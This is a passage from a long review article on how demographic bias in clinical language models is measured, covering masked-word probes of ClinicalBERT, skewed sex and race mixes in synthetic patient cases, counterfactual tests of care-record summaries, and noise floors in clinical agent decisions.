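3. Hide "diabetes" as well and read them again, because the model may favor "man" whatever the diagnosis. Suppose "man" now gets 25% and "woman" 20%.
4. Take the logarithm of each ratio. For "man" this is log(30/25), or 0.18, and for "woman" it is log(10/20), or −0.69. A score above zero means that mentioning diabetes made the word more likely.
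5. Repeat with many sentences and test whether the scores for male and female words differ by more than chance.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) made early use of this method on clinical models in *Hurtful Words*. They took SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes. They tested eight topics, including diabetes, HIV and addiction. Before the extra training, scores for male and female words differed significantly for two topics. Afterwards they differed significantly for seven, and male words scored higher in all seven. For diabetes, the scores were 0.205 for male words and −0.865 for female words.

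Zhang and colleagues tested the same sentences on the same model before and after extra training on MIMIC, so the extra training must have caused the shift. They conclude that the model had picked up the male majority in the notes. Their example is high blood pressure, which affects men and women about equally in the general population, while 55.8% of the MIMIC patients whose discharge notes mention it were men.

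But the model matches the notes less closely than it seems to. Step 3 is supposed to remove the model's general preference for male words, and about 56% of the records in the study's largest test sample were for men, so the figure of 55.8% for high blood pressure is average. A model that had learned the notes accurately should have scored male and female words about equally for this condition, but it scored male words at 0.440 and female words at −0.402. The mismatch is even clearer for mental illness, where women were a slight majority in the notes and the model still favored male words. Training on the notes created these associations, but the proportions of men and women in the notes don't explain them.

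In the best-known example from *Hurtful Words*, Zhang and colleagues had the language model SciBERT complete a sentence, adapted from a MIMIC note, about where a violent patient was sent. The model filled in "hospital" when the patient was described as white or Caucasian and "prison" when the patient was described as black or African American. This was the original SciBERT, which had not yet been trained on any clinical notes, so it must have learned the association elsewhere, and the example is not evidence about hospital notes.

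Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a model whose internal representation of a note would not reveal the patient's sex. A separate classifier could still recover it, ranking a pair of patients correctly 87% of the time, down from 92%. As with race in the nursing notes, the information was spread too widely to remove easily.

The choice of bias score can also change the result. In *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023) had BERT and three biomedical models complete sentences such as "A woman is diagnosed with ___". Each model tended to give similar diagnoses for different groups of patients. ClinicalBERT, for example, gave pneumonia as the diagnosis for almost every group. But when Kim and colleagues tested for a gender bias in coronary artery disease, one standard score linked the disease more strongly with men and another with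 women. A finding from a single score and a single set of sentences is therefore weak evidence.

### The 2026 audit of ClinicalBERT

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tried to compare a model directly with its training notes. ClinicalBERT is based on BERT, which was trained on general text. Further training on biomedical articles produced BioBERT, and training BioBERT on about two million notes from MIMIC-III produced ClinicalBERT.

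Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and inserted a description of the patient, using eight combinations of race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and sex. One sentence became "The black male patient requested not to unwrap". Soetan then hid the word "requested" and measured the probability the model assigned to it. In this test the sentence states the patient's race and sex and the hidden word describes behavior, whereas Zhang and colleagues hid the patient's sex.

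For words such as "agitated" and "refused", the score was:

log P(word | sentence, group) − log P(word | same sentence, "white male")

A negative score means the model gives the word a lower probability for that group than for a White man. For words about patients' own decisions, such as "requested" and "agreed", Soetan compared the probabilities without taking logarithms.

The paper lists 17 statistically significant differences. The strongest were for "requested" and "agreed", which were less likely for Black men and Black women than for White men. "Agitated" was less likely for Black men and women and more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. "Refused" was less likely for Black women, Hispanic men and White women.

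Soetan next counted how often each word appears in MIMIC-III notes on patients of each race and checked whether the differences ran in the same direction as in the model. They ran in the opposite direction in 21 of 32 comparisons (65.6%), including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the bias is "predominantly model-generated rather than data-inherited", and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to fix it on its own.

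The main example is "refused", which appears 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 7.75 times in notes on White patients. If the model's predictions had matched this ratio, the score for Black patients would have been log(15.38/7.75), or about +0.69. The average score was −0.12, so the model made "refused" about 12% less likely for Black patients. Only the result for Black women was statistically significant.

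This looks like strong evidence that the notes were not the source, but there are several problems with the comparison.

Soetan took each patient's race from the hospital's database, while ClinicalBERT was trained only on the text of the notes. If a nurse wrote "pt refused meds" about a Black patient without mentioning race, the sentence raises Soetan's count for Black patients, but the model can't learn anything about the word "black" from it. Even when a note states the patient's race, it may do so too far from the word "refused" for both to fit in the 512 tokens that BERT models can process at once. A better benchmark would count "refused" only in passages that also state the patient's race. Adam and colleagues showed that notes contain indirect clues to race, but a test that inserts the word "black" into a short sentence mostly measures what the model learned about that word.

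The model trained on general text and biomedical articles before it trained on the notes, so it could have inherited an association that is missing from MIMIC from those earlier stages. Running the same 98 sentences through BioBERT would show which associations existed before the model trained on any notes. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with SciBERT, but Soetan doesn't report one.

**The word counts seem to be very small.** MIMIC-III contains about two million notes, but every published rate for Black patients is a multiple of 0.769 per 10,000 words. This is what a sample of only 13,000 words would produce. The rates for the other groups fit samples of about 89,000 words for White patients, 2,400 for Hispanic patients and 2,100 for Asian patients. If this is right, the actual number of mentions can be worked out:

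| Word | Patients compared with White patients | Rate per 10,000 words (group / White) | Implied mentions (group / White) | Model's prediction compared with White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused | Black | 15.38 / 7.75 | 20 / 69 | Lower for women |
| requested | Black | 8.46 / 4.49 | 11 / 40 | Lower for both sexes |
| declined | Black | 8.46 / 5.96 | 11 / 53 | Lower for both sexes |
| agreed | Black | 5.38 / 5.17 | 7 / 46 | Lower for both sexes |
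| agitated | Black | 4.62 / 4.38 | 6 / 39 | Lower for both sexes |
| agitated | Hispanic | 4.17 / 4.38 | 1 / 39 | Higher for men |

Five of the significant results that supposedly contradict the notes come from the last three rows. In each, the notes show almost no difference between the groups, and one mention more or fewer would turn the contradiction into agreement. The difference for "refused" is larger, but it appears to be based on about 20 mentions, some of which could be about the same patient.

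The benchmark rates are also split by race but not by sex. They compare all Black patients with all White patients, while the model's predictions are for a Black woman and a White man.

The paper's abstract overstates its significant findings, reporting 32 when its tables of significant results list 17. The 32 includes results from an appendix table that covers every combination of four words and three racial groups, whether or not the model's difference was significant. The totals for each race match exactly if another four words were counted the same way, which would make 24 comparisons by race plus the eight significant results for decision words.

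The notes still don't explain the models' results when only the 17 significant ones are counted. One of the 17 compares White women with White men, so the counts by race can't be used to check it. Of the other 16, 13 go in the opposite direction from the notes, a higher share than the 65.6% in the paper. But these 13 include the five near-ties, and two more depend on words that never appear in the very small sample of notes on Asian patients.

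Some of the 17 may also be chance findings. Soetan reports that all of them remained significant after a standard correction for running many tests. But two had p-values of 0.050, at the uncorrected limit, and Soetan also mentions tests with p-values above it. A correction that included those tests would have excluded the two borderline results. If Soetan tested all twelve words in the frequency table against all seven comparison groups, only the four results for "requested" and "agreed" among Black patients would remain significant.

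**Soetan uses "amplification" in an unusual sense**, for any case in which a difference in the model's output runs in the opposite direction to the difference in the notes. The word would normally mean that the model had enlarged a difference, but the audit can't detect that because it compares directions and not sizes. If the model greatly exaggerated a small difference in the notes, the audit would count this as *reflecting* the notes. A difference that runs against the notes would be better described as added by the model, provided that it didn't come from the earlier training text.

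ClinicalBERT probably treats "requested" and "agreed" as less likely for Black patients, at least in the sentences it was tested on. Soetan acknowledges that inserted phrases like "black female patient" may be rare in real notes, and that overall word frequencies don't account for context. Because of these limits, the audit can't establish that most of the bias originated in the model, and it is little reason to give up on changing the training data.

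### From a hidden word to a finished note

Probing a model takes little effort and can reveal associations. If changing "white male" to "black female" in an otherwise identical sentence alters the probability of "refused", the model's predictions depend on the patient's race or sex, which a developer can then investigate.

The effect on a generated note is much harder to predict. Suppose a text generator had the same 12% relative difference and gave "refused" a probability of 20% at some point in a note on a White patient. For a Black patient, the probability would be about 17.6%. If the software samples words according to their probabilities, "refused" would appear at that point in two or three fewer notes in every hundred. If it always chooses the most likely word, the difference might change nothing, or it might change which word is chosen and, as a result, the rest of the sentence.

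A model drafting a real note usually has a transcript or the patient's earlier notes, so whether it writes "refused" probably depends mainly on whether those sources report a refusal. The associations found by probing could therefore matter less in practice. But a full record also contains the kind of indirect clues to race that Adam and colleagues found, so the associations could have a larger effect than in a short test sentence.

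Models that write notes also differ from ClinicalBERT in that they predict the next word and have usually gone through preference training. Soetan leaves both differences to future research.

Tests that hide a single word can't reveal some failures. A discharge summary could avoid every term on the lists of stigmatizing language and still leave out that a patient missed her tablets because she couldn't afford them. Someone has to compare the summary with the record it came from to find that omission.

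## Bias in invented patients and synthetic notes

Real clinical notes are hard to share because even a note without names can contain enough detail to identify someone. Researchers therefore use language models to write synthetic notes, which can train other models or serve as teaching cases for medical students. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) calls synthetic cases a "tempting training corpus" because they bypass privacy constraints.

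Some synthetic notes are rewrites of real ones. Liu and colleagues, for example, had small models rephrase MIMIC notes. Rewriting loses the privacy benefit, since each new note still describes a real patient, but it can provide more training data when real notes are scarce. When Liu and colleagues added rewritten notes to the training data of a program that assigns diagnosis codes, its score on 391 rare codes rose from 0.04 to 0.10 out of 1.

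Other synthetic notes are entirely invented. If the prompt says only "a patient with a heart attack", the model still has to make the patient a man or a woman, and the proportions over a thousand cases show its default. Having a model fill in hidden words can reveal similar associations, but an invented note is a finished text that somebody might use.

### Seven models and ten disorders in French

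Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, fine-tuned seven open models on 2,048 French clinical cases. The models came from the Llama, BLOOM, Vigogne and BioMistral families and had 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The patients in the cases were 51% male and 48% female, which is not significantly different from an even split.

The researchers then prompted the models to write new cases. Each prompt gave clinical details from a real case, such as "vomiting" or a low hemoglobin level. A third of the prompts asked for a man, a third for a woman, and a third didn't specify the sex. The researchers collected 100 usable texts for each combination of ten disorders, seven models and three kinds of prompt, for a total of 21,000 cases. Software identified each patient's sex from French grammar, which distinguishes "un patient" from "une patiente". In a hand check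 of 350 cases, the software was right 98% of the time.

The main measure is the Gender Gap:

Gender Gap = percentage of male patients − percentage of female patients

Prompts that didn't specify the patient's sex produced 64.4% male and 33.5% female patients. This gap (male minus female) was 30.9 points, compared with 3 points in the fine-tuning cases. Ducel and colleagues compare the result with a gap of zero, but the ten disorders together affect slightly more women than men. If the output had matched the paper's prevalence figures, about 46% of the patients would have been male, for a gap of about −7 points.

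The table shows nine of the disorders. The output percentages are calculated from the paper's male-to-female ratios and exclude the roughly 2% of texts in which the patient's sex was unclear.

| Disorder | Male patients in the output | Male patients in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 89% | 60% |
| Prostate cancer | 89% | 100% |
| Sickle cell anemia | 87% | 47% |
| Bladder cancer | 83% | 80% |
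| COVID-19 | 79% | 62% |
| Colon cancer | 76% | 50% |
| Depression | 64% | 33% |
| Ovarian cancer | 13% | 0% |
| Breast cancer | 11% | 1% |

The models wrote about eight male heart attack patients for every female one, a Gender Gap of about 78 points, compared with 20 in reality. They also wrote more men than women with depression and osteoporosis, though both conditions affect more women. About one in nine of their prostate cancer patients was a woman, and about one in eight of their ovarian cancer patients was a man. There are too few transgender patients with these cancers to explain such rates.

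When the prompt stated a sex, the models failed to follow it in about 12% of the texts. In about 10% the patient was the opposite sex, and in about 2% the grammar was mixed. The failure rate was highest for breast cancer (23.8%), mostly because the models wrote about women when the prompt asked for men. For heart attacks it was 7.7%.

### Where the extra men came from

The fine-tuning cases can't explain this skew on their own, because they were almost evenly split between male and female patients. They probably taught the models little about how often patients are male, since the prompts stated each patient's sex and the models only had to repeat it. Ducel and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. When a later prompt left the sex out, the models probably relied on what they had learned in pretraining.

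This argument has some gaps. The 51% figure covers all the fine-tuning cases, so those about heart attacks could still have been mostly male. The symptoms and test results in the prompts may have contained clues to a patient's sex, much as the nursing notes studied by Adam and colleagues contained clues to race. French also uses the masculine as its generic form, so "un patient" is sometimes the default wording.

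A similar skew appears in English without any of the French cases. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 1,000 short cases for each of 15 heart and blood vessel conditions, using prompts that named only the condition. Of GPT-4o's heart attack patients, 93% were men, compared with about 61% of real patients in the United States. GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients men, although about half of real ones are women.

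GPT-4o did somewhat better than GPT-4 overall. It overrepresented men for 11 of the 15 conditions, by 19 percentage points on average, while GPT-4 overrepresented them for 14, by an average of 30 points. GPT-4o overrepresented women for the other four conditions.

Krieger and colleagues suggest that the skew came from general training text, including a medical literature that has long underrepresented women with heart disease. That seems likely, but neither study traced the skew to particular documents. Both show clearly that the output departs from real disease frequencies, but not that hospital records caused this. Running the French models on the same prompts before fine-tuning would at least separate the effect of the 2,048 cases from that of earlier training.

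The software settings don't explain the French result either. Ducel and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and limited each choice to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. This limit could eliminate a sex that already had a very low probability, but it can't turn an even split into 64% men and 34% women.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

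Much of this research copies a design that Zack, Lehman and colleagues used in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024). They wrote ten prompts asking for a short patient description, ran each one 100 times for 18 conditions, and compared the race and sex of the invented patients with US statistics.

GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97% of sarcoidosis cases and a Black woman in 81%. Among patients whose sex it stated, 97% of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis were women. For conditions that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, most of the patients it invented were men. GPT-4 generally underrepresented Hispanic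 and Asian patients, except in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them.

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference, so the imbalance was already in the model's probabilities. GPT-4 seems to have written a typical patient each time instead of drawing one from a varied population. Each case is believable by itself, but a thousand of them together don't match any real patient population.

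In 2025, researchers tried similar prompts on seven open models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi families, which generated 140,000 records covering 20 diseases. The larger models in each family tended to exaggerate demographic differences more. About 52% of Americans with high blood pressure are men. Among the patients with high blood pressure that the Qwen models generated, the share of men was 47% for the smallest model and 97% for the largest. It rose from 85% to 96% in the Llama 2 family and from 81% to 94% in the Yi family.

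But the trend with size was not statistically significant and had exceptions. For example, 78% of the largest Yi model's multiple sclerosis patients were women, close to the real 76%. The results for race were even less consistent. About 15% of patients with high blood pressure are Black in reality, but the smaller Yi model made 1% of them Black and the larger one made 77% Black. All seven models underrepresented Hispanic patients, by 12 percentage points on average.

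In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) at Flinders University in Australia repeated the GPT-4 test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. They collected 36,000 cases and specified a US population in the prompts. They counted a condition as misrepresented if any group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

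| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions misrepresented by race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions misrepresented by sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

Reasoning didn't fix the problem, and for race it may have made it worse. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning for 20 of DeepSeek-R1's cases and found that the model chose a patient's race or sex using phrases such as "more prevalent in", without giving figures. Such reasoning could turn a modest difference in risk into a rule about who gets the disease, but 20 cases are too few to establish this. The GPT-4 results also come from the earlier publication, not from a new run with identical prompts. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

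### Drug references and prescriptions in psychiatric notes

A synthetic note can also be biased in what it says about the patient. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had two small models, one Llama and one Mistral, write British psychiatric records for 12,960 invented patients. The patients covered every combination of eight features, including age, sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and medication. Each model wrote an initial assessment, a letter, a referral and a care plan for each patient, for a total of more than 100,000 documents.

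The patients differed only in their stated ethnicity, which was White British, Afro-Caribbean or first-generation Afro-Caribbean. Llama used the word "marijuana" 25 times in the White British records and 1,189 times in the two Afro-Caribbean sets, an average of about 595 per set, or 24 times as many. It used "cocaine" 259 and 1,857 times, or 3.6 times as many per set. Mistral showed a much smaller difference, with 26 and 77 mentions of marijuana, or 1.5 times as many per set.

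These word counts may include statements that a patient does *not* use cocaine, and Llama sometimes repeated whole passages. At most about 3% of the documents in each Afro-Caribbean set mention marijuana. Sharoff and colleagues don't give the split for "cannabis", the usual British word, which Llama used more than three times as often as "marijuana". Still, the large gap for two drugs is hard to attribute to chance, and nothing else in the patients' descriptions could justify it.

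The bias probably didn't come from hospital records. Sharoff and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have been pretrained on real patient files, and the style of the output supports this. The referral letters included textbook-style explanations of common antidepressants, which psychiatrists would not include when writing to each other. Some were addressed to courts.

Baker, a professor of mental health nursing, reviewed a sample of 192 documents for clinical accuracy. The problems, mostly in Llama's output, included:

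- valproate, a mood stabilizer that can seriously harm a fetus, for a woman of childbearing age;
- doses at or above the top of the recommended range, especially for lamotrigine and quetiapine;
- several drugs at once without a clear need;
- quetiapine, an antipsychotic, as a sleeping aid.

Some of this may be outdated practice, since doctors used to prescribe valproate to young women more freely, or it may be simple error. The study doesn't show which, because it didn't compare the prescriptions with older guidelines and gives no rate for each problem. It also doesn't report whether unsuitable prescriptions were more common for one ethnic group.

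### What ordinary quality checks leave out

Developers usually check synthetic notes for accuracy and usefulness, but notes can pass both checks and still be biased. One unusually thorough example is the study by Liu and colleagues, in which models rewrote 4.6 million MIMIC notes. The team checked facts and, in a sample of about 6,000 notes, measured how closely the rewrites matched the originals in wording and medical concepts. They also trained programs on the originals and on the rewrites to compare their usefulness.

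The rewrites worked about as well as the originals for predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the billing category of a stay. Scores for detailed diagnosis codes fell by 4 to 10 points, mainly because the rewrites lost details. When a model rewrote its own output five times in a row, the readmission predictions held steady but the coding scores gradually declined.

Liu and colleagues also checked fairness, which many evaluations skip. For the death and readmission predictions, they compared older with younger patients, women with men, and white with nonwhite patients. They measured how much the groups differed in how often the program predicted the outcome and in its error rates. Neither difference changed significantly when the program learned from rewrites, so the rewriting didn't seem to add bias to these two predictions.

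This test would not detect bias already in the original notes. Suppose a program trained on the originals misses 20% of deaths among white patients and 30% among nonwhite patients. If a program trained on the rewrites misses the same percentages, the test shows no change. The published results also average the comparisons by age, sex and ethnicity together, so smaller gaps on the others could hide a larger gap on one.

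The fairness test covered predictions, not the text, so it would not show whether a rewrite kept the word "noncompliant", dropped the patient's explanation for missing a dose, or described an outdated treatment. The separate error analysis found confusion about when events happened, which could make a past treatment look current. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of bias may remain.

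A reviewer can't check an invented patient against a real record, but can judge whether the case is medically plausible. Each case of a Black woman with sarcoidosis is plausible on its own, so a reviewer can tell that a model generates too many of them only by counting patients across the whole batch.

### Which mix of patients is right?

Researchers need a baseline to judge whether a batch of invented patients is skewed, and they disagree about what it should be. Zack et al., Docking et al. and Krieger et al. all compare the output with real disease statistics. Ducel et al. consider both those statistics and an equal split, and find problems with each.

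Inventing equal numbers of male and female patients makes no sense for prostate cancer. Following real statistics avoids this problem, but those statistics count only diagnosed patients, and doctors miss some diseases more often in one sex. Ducel and colleagues point to heart attacks in women, and to depression and osteoporosis in men. Synthetic notes that matched the statistics would also underrepresent these patients, and could reinforce the idea that they don't get the disease.

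A third option is to correct the statistics for underdiagnosis. Suppose a hospital's records show 60 men and 40 women with heart attacks, but its doctors recognize 90% of heart attacks in men and only 75% in women. The true numbers would be about 67 men and 53 women, so the target would be 56% men instead of 60%. The detection rates in this example are invented. Real ones are hard to find because the records don't include the heart attacks that doctors missed.

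Even uncorrected statistics vary with the place and the patients counted. Using mainly French hospital data, Ducel and colleagues put the male share of colon cancer patients at 50%, while the US figure used to judge the seven open models was 57%. Accurate statistics can also reflect social conditions, not just biology. Ducel and colleagues note that poverty and violence contribute to women's higher rate of depression.

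The best mix of invented patients depends on the purpose. A simulation of a particular hospital should match that hospital's patients. A test for bias needs enough patients in each group, which usually means equal numbers. A teacher might include extra cases of women with heart attacks, because students need practice recognizing them.

The dispute over which baseline to use hardly matters for heart attacks. Men made up 89% of the French models' cases and 93% of GPT-4o's, far from an equal split, the recorded 60% or so, or any figure that corrects for missed diagnoses in women. The baseline matters more for smaller deviations, such as bladder cancer in the French study, where the output was within a few points of the hospital figures. None of these studies measured whether skewed cases change how students or doctors treat patients.

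### Stating the patient's sex or race in the prompt

Ducel and colleagues recommend stating demographic details in the prompt, which lets the developer choose the mix. In their experiment, prompts that asked for men and women in equal numbers produced a combined Gender Gap of about −0.6 points, compared with 30.9 when the prompts left the sex out. For a realistic set of heart attack patients, a developer could randomly choose "man" 60% of the time and "woman" 40%, then put the result in each prompt. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* uses this approach, drawing patients' demographics from set distributions. Models sometimes generate patients who don't match the prompt, so the developer should also check the output and replace any mismatches.

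General instructions work less well. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group, the mix of patients barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it wrote too many women and Black patients for every disease. One explanation is that each request was separate, so the model had no record of the patients it had already written. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier cases so that it can vary the next one, but they haven't tested this.

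Choosing the mix of patients doesn't control what the model writes about each one. In the psychiatric records, the word "Afro-Caribbean" in the prompt caused the additional drug references. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) tested four models by having them simulate people with stated demographics answering a depression questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 24, average scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than in US survey data for every group that the researchers could compare.

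Leaving out ethnicity where it has no medical relevance would remove it as a trigger for bias, but the model may then choose one by default. A developer who specifies ethnicity needs to check the content of the notes as well as the number of patients in each group. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) includes a tool for a similar check on sex. The tool changes the patient's sex in a finished set of notes and compares the discharge summaries a model writes from each version.

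## Changing the patient's identity and comparing the generated text

Invented patients reveal a model's defaults, but most hospital software works from the record of a real patient. The question is then whether the model would have written something different if the same patient had been a man, or White, or twenty years younger. A counterfactual test answers this as follows:

1. Take a real record, or a transcript of a visit.
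2. Make a copy that differs only in the patient's identity, so that "Mrs Smith" becomes "Mr Smith" and "she" becomes "he". Leave out records where the swap makes no sense, such as one that mentions a mastectomy.
3. Have the model write the same document from both versions, with the same instructions.
4. Compare the wording, the content and any recommendations.
5. Run one version again unchanged, to find out how much the output varies on its own.
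6. Repeat this for many records and check whether the differences run in a consistent direction.

Many studies leave out step 5, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### 617 care records from London

The most detailed test on real records comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used records that a London local authority kept between 2010 and 2020. Social workers assessing an older person write a short "pen portrait" of their needs. Rickman selected portraits of 200 to 500 words that did not mention domestic violence or sex-specific body parts.

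Llama 3, an open model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation of each portrait and then wrote a version with the sex swapped. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting words like "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models then summarized both versions: Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and two older models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarized each version six times with different length limits, for a total of 29,616 summaries. Rickman compared the men's and women's summaries in three ways:

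- **Sentiment:** two programs scored how positive or negative each summary was.
- **Themes:** Rickman counted words about physical health, mental health and appearance, along with subjective words such as "rude".
- **Single words:** statistical tests looked for words that appeared more often for one sex, with a correction for the large number of words tested.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of these measures. BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative and contained about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. The differences in single words were much larger:

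| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person. For one 84-year-old living alone, the man's summary mentioned a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The woman's summary, from the same facts, was "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another case, the man's summary said he had been treated in hospital for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", which became "subsequent health complications" in the woman's.

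The model could produce such differences by leaving out a woman's diagnoses or by inventing some for the man. Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term appeared in the summary but not in the original record. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mostly from leaving out women's health problems or describing them vaguely.

The older models tended to include different facts for women and men. BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out for the man. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for a significant result. Rickman points out, however, that a single such sentence could influence a care worker.

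The sentiment scores are the weakest part of the evidence. Scores from the two programs had a correlation of only 0.09, and neither program was designed for care records. Rickman had dropped a third program because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, before any model had summarized them. Llama 3 also prepared the text that it later summarized, which might have helped its results. But the same measurements found no differences for Llama 3 and a lot for Gemma, so the method itself doesn't seem to create them. About 400 synthetic notes gave the same pattern for both models.

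Rickman did not test whether care workers would act differently after reading the summaries. Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that makes a woman seem more independent could plausibly lead to her getting less help, although an in-person assessment might correct the impression.

### Remarks in visit notes

The same method could test visit notes that a model drafts from a conversation between patient and clinician. An auditor could insert an angry remark into a transcript, change only the patient's race or sex, and count how often the remark reaches the note. This count would miss differences in how the model describes the same behavior. For example, given otherwise identical transcripts, a model might call one patient hostile, which blames him, but say another was frustrated by the long wait, which gives a reason for his behavior.

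An auditor could have another language model compare the notes. It could check far more notes than clinicians could read, but it may have biases of its own, as did the sentiment program that Rickman rejected. The same precaution would work for a language model. The auditor would give it matching texts that differ only in the patient's identity and see whether its assessment changes.

### An early test of predicted costs and deaths

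In an early and often cited study, *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave real patient cases to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and had them predict hospitalization, cost and death. The models tended to project higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. GPT-3.5-turbo predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and up to 62.3% of Black patients, according to a review by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*. Yang and colleagues also found racial differences in the patient backgrounds the models made up and the treatments they recommended.

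Both models are several generations old, so we can learn little from the study about current ones. Yang and colleagues observe that the biases mirror real disparities in health care. But a model could have learned these biases from journal articles about disparities, without training on any patient records.

### How often the answer changes by itself

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a recommendation can change even when the case does not. Suppose an auditor changes the patient's sex in 100 cases and the model's recommendation changes in 12 of them. The auditor then runs the original 100 cases again, and the recommendation changes in 10, a rate called the noise floor. Most of the 12 changes would probably have happened anyway, so the 12% figure probably overstates the bias.

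It is tempting to subtract one number from the other and call the remaining 2% the bias, or to declare the model fair if the first number is below the second. Both are mistakes. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derive the exact relationship for a yes-or-no decision:

expected share of changed answers = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

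Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 30% of runs for a man and 20% of runs for an otherwise identical woman, a 10-point bias. Two runs for the man disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two runs for the woman 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, so runs for the same patient disagree 37% of the time on average. One run for the man and one for the woman disagree 38% of the time. The 10-point bias adds only one point of disagreement because the increase is the square of the difference between the two rates, and 0.1 squared is 0.01.

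If the auditor measured the noise floor only on the male version, the share of changed answers (38%) would be below the floor (42%), and the model would appear to pass.

The solution is to count which way the answers change. In 100 such pairs, only the man would get the opioid in about 24, and only the woman in about 14. Without bias, the two numbers should be about equal, but a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 would still occur by chance about one time in seven. With 400 pairs, the expected split would be 96 to 56, which is very unlikely to be chance. This method can still miss a bias that favors men in some cases and women in others, because the two effects cancel out.

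### Noise floors in clinical decisions

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured noise floors with FairMedAgent, their software for testing clinical agents, which are models that work through a case in several steps. The agent judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, reassessed the patient after seeing the results, prescribed, and documented the visit. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing the patient and tracked six yes-or-no decisions.

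For the main model, which the software identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). The higher figure may partly reflect a vague question, since the model received no criteria for when to be cautious. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and model size didn't predict it.

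Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. Auditors who test for bias using mostly borderline cases should therefore expect a lot of random variation between runs. These are also the cases where a patient's identity seems most likely to change the decision.

Turning off random sampling, by setting the temperature to 0, removed the disagreement in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but not in a model they reached through a commercial service. Taking the majority of five runs cut the main model's floor by 39%. But a hospital that generates one note per patient uses a single run, so an audit of majority votes would test a different system from the one the hospital uses.

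These floors apply to the tested models, settings and decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues did not estimate bias between groups of patients, and 16 cases are too few for precise figures on each decision. In their first attempt, they used only four cases and estimated the main model's floor at 13.6%.

The result still casts doubt on earlier findings. In one audit of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. We can't tell how many of those changes were due to bias without noise floors for the same models and cases.

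Free text needs a different baseline for random variation, because almost every rerun of a summary changes some words. An auditor could count how often a particular feature, such as the word "unable", appears in repeated summaries of the same record. In Rickman's study, each count covered 3,702 summaries per sex for each model, so random variation should largely have averaged out.

### The November 2026 pain audit

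Doctors in the United States have often treated pain less aggressively in Black patients than in White patients, so pain treatment is a natural place to look for inherited bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning turned on or off. It used six cases written for the study, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone, and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain.

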